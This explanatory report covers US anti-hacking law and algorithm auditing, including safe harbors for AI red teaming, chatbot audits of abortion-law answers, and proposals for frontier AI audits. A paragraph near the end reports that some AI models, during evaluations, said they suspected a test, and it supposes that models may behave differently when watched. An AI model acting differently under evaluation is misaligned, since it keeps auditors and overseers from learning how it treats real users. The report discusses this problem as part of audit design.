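The plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr* appealed although they had won. The ACLU of DC explains that the ruling was only one judge's opinion and that no court order prevented the government from prosecuting the plaintiffs. The appeal began on May 28, 2020, according to the court-records service PacerMonitor. By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Van Buren v. United States*, which raised some of the same issues, so the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to wait. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren* in June 2021, and the appeals court never ruled on the case.

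Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, had searched a police database for personal purposes. Mann reports in *Justices narrow federal computer-fraud statute* that the Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, warned that the government's interpretation would make millions of people criminals. According to SCOTUSblog, her examples included embellishing an online dating profile and using a pseudonym on Facebook.

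The *Sandvig* plaintiffs had filed an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to a case) arguing that punishing breaches of terms of service would impair research into online discrimination. The Supreme Court's docket lists it under Kyratso (Karrie) Karahalios and others, with Esha Bhandari of the ACLU as their lawyer. In its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, the ACLU says that the Court cited the brief and government testimony that the plaintiffs had obtained in *Sandvig*.

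The ACLU also says the decision makes clear that violating a website's terms does not by itself create liability under the CFAA. Barrett's Facebook example supports that reading, but the case concerned a police officer with permission to use a police database, not a researcher on a public website. In *Knight Institute Comments on Supreme Court Decision in Van Buren*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the ruling but asked Congress to amend the CFAA to remove the remaining uncertainty.

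### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced a new charging policy to replace the one from 2014. The full text, in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of the department's manual for prosecutors, comes very close to describing the two planned studies. The department accepts that "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" might break a contract, but it will not argue that the breach cancels a user's authorization. Before charging anyone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must find that code or configuration, not merely a contract, divides the computer into separate areas, and that the defendant knowingly entered a forbidden one.

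Under the same policy, prosecutors should decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. This exemption would not help most discrimination audits, because the department defines security research as testing for, investigating or correcting security flaws. Auditors have to rely instead on the passage about fictional accounts.

On his web page, Sandvig writes that the department changed its policy "based on our research" and that "we have successfully changed the definition of hacking". The first claim is plausible because the examples closely match the lawsuit, although neither the policy nor the announcement names the case. The second is overstated. Congress has not changed the statute's definition of exceeding authorized access, and the Supreme Court narrowed its meaning in a separate case. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, gives defendants no rights they can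 enforce in court, and could be replaced as easily as its predecessor. A more accurate claim would be that the plaintiffs helped to narrow what federal prosecutors treat as hacking.

### What can still stop an audit

A website can still close a researcher's accounts, and it may be able to sue her. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, listed breach of contract and trespass among the possible claims in *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, written after the 2020 ruling. He would not have volunteered for the research team without the target websites' cooperation. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the 2022 policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, which private companies can bring. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group EFF, adds that some state anti-hacking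 laws are even broader than the federal one.

The Department of Justice will treat a person as unauthorized once she has received and understood a clear written demand to stay away. A company that discovers an audit can therefore bring back the risk of prosecution by sending a cease-and-desist letter. Goldman found it bizarre that such a letter, which is not a contract and often overreaches, might have more legal force than terms the user had agreed to.

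Researchers who test AI models face similar restrictions. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, leading companies' terms prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a rule or promise that shields people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* distinguishes a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue researchers, from a technical one, in which it also promises not to penalize them when enforcing its terms. Researchers need both because a company that promises not to sue can still end a study by suspending their accounts.

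HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding software flaws, has drafted a promise of this kind. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that HackerOne meant it to build on the Justice Department's policy. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to waive terms that would interfere with it, and not to sue. The word "authorized" matters because the CFAA punishes only unauthorized access. But the promise is voluntary and covers only the adopting company's systems.

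Legislation could bind unwilling companies. A bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would bar platforms from suing people who collect certain information for journalism or research, even if doing so violates the terms of service. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examines ten state bills on advanced AI and finds that none includes a safe harbor for security research done with AI.

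In the European Union, Article 40 of the 2022 Digital Services Act instead requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, including discrimination. A national regulator decides who qualifies. Researchers can then study a platform's own records, which few American auditors can do. However, Article 40 does not give researchers a right to create fictitious users, which they may still need to learn how a site would treat two people who differ only in race.

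## What later audits of platforms and AI models kept and changed

Later researchers kept most of the five designs from 2014 but changed the categories to suit the people who would use each new list. An academic sorting published studies needs different categories from a regulator who can demand a company's data.

### How the list of designs changed

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Jack Bandy of Northwestern University classified 62 published audits using categories from the 2014 paper. He dropped the noninvasive user audit, and he excluded nine papers because they examined how people experience an algorithm rather than what it does. He also separated carrier puppets, whose activity may affect real users, from ordinary sock puppets. In one of the three studies he classified as carrier puppet audits, Facebook advertisements for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men,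 although the targeting options were gender-neutral. The researchers acted as advertisers, a role that none of the 2014 designs covered.

In a monograph published the same year, with Danaé Metaxa as first author, Sandvig and colleagues defined algorithm audits more narrowly, as tests for a deficiency in a system "without direct access to the internals of that system". This definition excludes reading a platform's source code, which was one of Sandvig's own five audit designs. The group wanted to distinguish audits from the tests that companies run on their own products, such as A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and measures their reactions. An auditor measures the system itself, usually without its owner's consent, and draws conclusions only from many results taken together.

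The code audit remained useful to regulators, who may be able to demand the code. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) was written mainly for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which was about to gain powers over harmful online content. It recommends code audits to find out what a system is built to optimize, but warns that individual engineers at large companies rarely understand the whole platform. It also brings back the user survey to get a rough picture of problems that a regulator can then investigate by other means.

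The institute split the scraping audit into two methods. In what it still calls a scraping audit, a program collects what a web page displays, and a small change to the page's layout can break the program. In an API audit, the program uses an interface that the platform provides for other software. This is easier, but a public interface may not supply the data a regulator needs. Unlike an academic, a regulator with the right powers could order the platform to build a better one. The institute's crowdsourced audit also covers having people record their normal browsing with a browser extension, which the 2014 paper classed as a noninvasive user audit.

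In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and revised Bandy's categories again. Many websites are now so complex that researchers need automated browsers even to collect pages that are the same for everyone, so readers can infer little about a study's design from its use of one. Urman and her co-authors instead considered whether the researchers had modelled a particular kind of user. They also added a category for audits that platforms conduct themselves, which the 2021 monograph would have treated as internal testing.

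| 2014 design | *Problematic Machine Behavior* | Ada Lovelace Institute | Urman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Code audit | Code audit | Code audit |
| Noninvasive user audit | Dropped | User survey | Not included |
| Scraping audit | Direct scrape | Scraping audit; API audit | Non-personalized scrape |
| Sock puppet audit | Sock puppet; carrier puppet | Sock-puppet audit | Personalized scrape; repurposing |
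| Crowdsourced or collaborative audit | Crowdsourcing | Crowd-sourced audit | Crowdsourcing |
| None | None | None | Platform-led audit |

### Which designs researchers chose

The 2014 paper had called crowdsourcing the most promising design. The methods Bandy recorded for 62 studies include 30 uses of direct scraping, 16 of crowdsourcing, 12 of sock puppets, four of code audits and three of carrier puppets, a total of 65 because three studies combined two methods. Researchers therefore used scraping almost twice as often as crowdsourcing, despite its greater legal risk. Fifty-five of the studies appeared before 2020, before the courts had settled the matter. Cost may be one reason for the choice, since a script costs less than hundreds of paid testers.

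Crowdsourcing was especially rare in research on discrimination, the problem that inspired the 2014 proposal. Only two of the 21 discrimination audits used it, and both examined online prices, not race or gender. One likely reason is that a researcher cannot assign a race to a real tester.

Eleven of the 21 audits used direct scraping, often by including the trait being tested in the request itself. For example, Joy Buolamwini tested facial analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of people whose sex and skin tone she had recorded. Face++ had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. She did not need to create fake users, because the people in the photographs already differed in sex and skin tone.

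Crowdsourcing worked well when researchers needed facts that only real people could supply. In a 2019 study of the data that companies sell to advertisers, 183 users judged 40% of the information about themselves to be "not at all accurate", and some people listed as corporate executives were unemployed. Sock puppets could not have revealed these errors because they have no real personal details to compare with the data.

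Ordinary users also find problems without a researcher directing them. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which users exposed a system's harmful behaviour while using it, much as Priceline's customers had done by comparing their hotel bids. Such users may notice something that no researcher thought to test, but they usually cannot tell how common it is.

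Latanya Sweeney's study of advertisements combined both kinds of work. As Sandvig and colleagues recount in the 2021 monograph, she was searching Google for one of her own papers when an advertisement appeared with the headline "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record. A search for her colleague's name brought up an advertisement from the same company, but it did not mention an arrest. She then tested more than 2,000 names and measured a racial gap of up to 25%.

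### Whose experience the audits measure

Urman and colleagues found that most audits focused on a few platforms, on English, and on Western countries, particularly the United States. Most of the researchers also worked in the United States or a few European countries. This imbalance is hard to excuse in audits of public platforms, because a researcher almost anywhere can test a search engine or a social network.

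The imbalance limits how far the findings apply elsewhere. If an audit finds that a social network's algorithm favours right-leaning posts in the United States, the same algorithm might have a different effect in a country with several large parties, or under an authoritarian government, because it would be choosing from different posts. The 2021 monograph acknowledges that its authors know the American context best. The review has a similar limitation, since Urman and her co-authors searched for studies in English. They also looked for work in five other European languages and Mandarin, but found no empirical audits.

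Their second criticism concerns how auditors measure identity. Studies of discrimination tend to examine the same few traits and often treat gender and race as binary. A study that tests one trait at a time can also miss the people who fare worst. Buolamwini's audit found disparities by gender and by skin tone, but the gap was wider when she considered both traits together. Bandy therefore called for more audits that combine traits, as the 2020 housing audit did with its profiles of Black women.

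### An audit of chatbots' answers about abortion law

In 2026, Metaxa's lab at the University of Pennsylvania presented an audit of what chatbots tell people about abortion law, which has varied greatly between US states since the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. In an interview with Penn Engineering, Metaxa said the researchers first established a ground truth, or set of correct answers, by compiling every state's law, including limits by week of pregnancy and exceptions for cases such as sexual assault. They then collected thousands of responses from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to questions that real people might ask.

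On average, about 78% of the responses were accurate. Accuracy ranged from 44% for North Dakota, which has many restrictions, to 99% for Vermont, which has few. Metaxa calls this a "double burden" because people under stricter laws also receive less reliable information about them.

The lab had developed its method in a pilot study, *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, in which Encarnación and Metaxa tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both since replaced by newer models, on the abortion laws of Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They based six questions on Reddit posts. Three were about waiting periods for a D&C, a procedure used for abortions and other purposes, and three were about restrictions more generally. The researchers asked each question three times for each state and model, clearing the history between runs so that earlier answers would not affect later ones.

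They asked for yes-or-no answers to four of the questions and longer answers to all six, which produced 72 short responses and 108 long ones. Of the long responses, 34% were incorrect and 45% were incomplete. ChatGPT, for example, described a mandatory 24-hour waiting period in New Jersey that does not exist.

The pilot found the opposite pattern to the later audit. Answers were most often correct for Alabama, which bans abortion, and least often correct for New Jersey, which has no restrictions. The pilot was small and used older models, but the choice of questions may also have mattered. A chatbot that always answered "yes" when asked whether a state had a waiting period would be right about Alabama and wrong about New Jersey. If it also always answered "yes" when asked whether an abortion was legal, it would be right about Vermont and often wrong about North Dakota. A large gap in accuracy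 between states could therefore come partly from a tendency to give the same answer. Researchers can check for this by asking each question in two forms, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with the correct answer "no".

These studies most resemble the scraping audit among the 2014 designs, although the researchers typed the questions by hand in the pilot. They varied the state named in the question but did not vary the identity of the person asking. Testing whether a chatbot treats a user in North Dakota differently from one in Vermont would require sock puppets with different locations or histories.

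The studies also differ from a résumé test in that they compare error rates, because a chatbot should give different answers about Vermont and North Dakota. The researcher has to establish the right answer for each state, which takes legal research, and the list of correct answers becomes outdated when a state changes its law. In a résumé test, the employer should treat Emily and Lakisha alike, so the researcher can detect discrimination without knowing which applicant deserved the job.

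Free text is harder to score than whether an advertisement appears, because a paragraph about the law can be true and still omit the exception that matters to the reader. In the pilot, the researchers read every long response and judged its correctness and completeness separately. They also checked whether repeated answers to the same question agreed, and only 19% of the sets of three did. They acknowledged that a strict rule lowered this figure, since answers that cited different sources counted as inconsistent even when their content was similar.

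The format of the question can change the result as well. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting. The best systems chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given several options, but their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer freely. An audit that uses only multiple-choice questions may therefore make a chatbot look more reliable than it is in conversation. The study's questions came from six regional BBC services, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, which also avoided some of the field's bias towards American sources.

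Metaxa's team combined its accuracy results with national data on pregnancies and estimated that more than 1.3 million people could be receiving incorrect information at any given time. Metaxa calls the estimate extremely conservative. The audit tested chatbots and did not observe pregnant people using them, so the figure is best read as how many people the errors could affect.

### The book *Auditing AI*

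*Auditing AI* (2026) has eleven authors, including Sandvig, Karahalios, Metaxa and Esha Bhandari, the plaintiffs' lawyer from the ACLU. The ESC Center, which Sandvig directs, commissioned the book as an accessible guide to holding AI accountable, according to the centre's *Auditing AI Book Released*. Its supporters include a technology ethics laboratory run by the University of Notre Dame and IBM.

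The paper argues that AI systems should undergo "robust audits" and that the results can benefit companies as well as the public. It explains what a good audit includes, how to interpret one and what people can do with the results. It begins with failures, such as false arrests after facial recognition software misidentified people with dark skin, and then describes audits that led governments or companies to change their practices.

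Metaxa told Penn Engineering that the book is for people who encounter opaque systems at work or in daily life. One such person was a human rights lawyer negotiating a settlement with a social media company over content filters that allegedly discriminated against some users. The company had told him it could not reduce the bias or track improvement over time. Metaxa confirmed that it could do both and described the evaluations he should request. Metaxa also suggests that organizations ask for an audit before they sign a contract for an AI service. Because the supplier wants the sale, a customer can obtain information that an outside researcher cannot.

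### Audits with inside access

Metaxa and colleagues hope that governments will eventually require companies to give auditors data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper access for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Independent auditors would check these companies' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. Depending on the purpose of the audit, they could examine a model's internals and training, examine the company's records and use of computing power, and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, some auditors might see sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Frank Pasquale's proposal to let trusted experts examine secret algorithms was similar but covered much less.

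Brundage and his co-authors define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The authors consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and covers risks across the company, so they depend less on its statements. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
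- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less on trust and to examine more of the company's systems and processes. In January 2026, the authors did not consider it feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification and would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. It was not yet feasible either.

Auditors with inside access could answer questions that audits from outside leave open. Sweeney could not tell whether advertisers had deliberately targeted Black-sounding names or Google's system had learned that people who searched for those names clicked on arrest advertisements more often. The advertisers' instructions and the click records could show which had happened. Inside auditors could also examine a model that a company uses only internally, or check how well the company protects its models from theft. Researchers who see only a public chatbot's answers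 would learn little about either.

Outside researchers, however, can choose a question that the company would prefer to avoid, test several competitors in the same way and publish without permission. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers who now grant access can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Some co-authors work for organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and could gain business from the proposal. The two kinds of audit complement each other, and a government that required inside audits would still have good reason to protect outside researchers.

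Neither kind can rely, as housing testers could, on the target being unaware of the test. During evaluations, some AI models have produced responses saying they suspected a test. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, an audit may not show how it treats ordinary users. Questions from real conversations, such as the Reddit posts in the abortion pilot, may be harder to recognise as a test than an elaborate scenario. Inside access would not remove the problem, because even AAL-4 is designed to detect deception by the company, not changes in the model's behaviour during a test.

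### Whether audits change anything

Some audits have led to improvements. Bandy cites a follow-up to Buolamwini's study as evidence that publicly naming biased systems can lead companies to improve them. In another study in his review, researchers tested a new way to rank job candidates in LinkedIn's search. Results were representative by gender for 95% of searches, up from 50% with the old method, and LinkedIn then introduced the new method worldwide. Such a direct result is easier to achieve when the company takes part, since outsiders cannot replace the algorithm themselves.

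Bandy also argues that fixing an algorithm can be the wrong goal. If a court uses software in an unjust criminal justice process, making the software's errors more equal could leave the injustice in place, so he would rather abolish the software.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies that use AI tools in hiring to publish audit reports. Metaxa, who calls it the first law to require audits, told Penn Engineering that it has many limitations, which their group described in a recent paper, but that it is a start.

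Publishing a report gives applicants and regulators information they would otherwise struggle to get. But a duty to publish doesn't require anyone to correct what the report reveals, so it is weaker than the 1984 rules for SABRE, which required disclosure and also prohibited biased rankings.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended broader powers for regulators of online platforms. Regulators would examine companies' policies and internal processes, interview staff and measure outcomes, using technical audits as one part of an inspection. They could also penalize platforms that refuse or disrupt independent audits.
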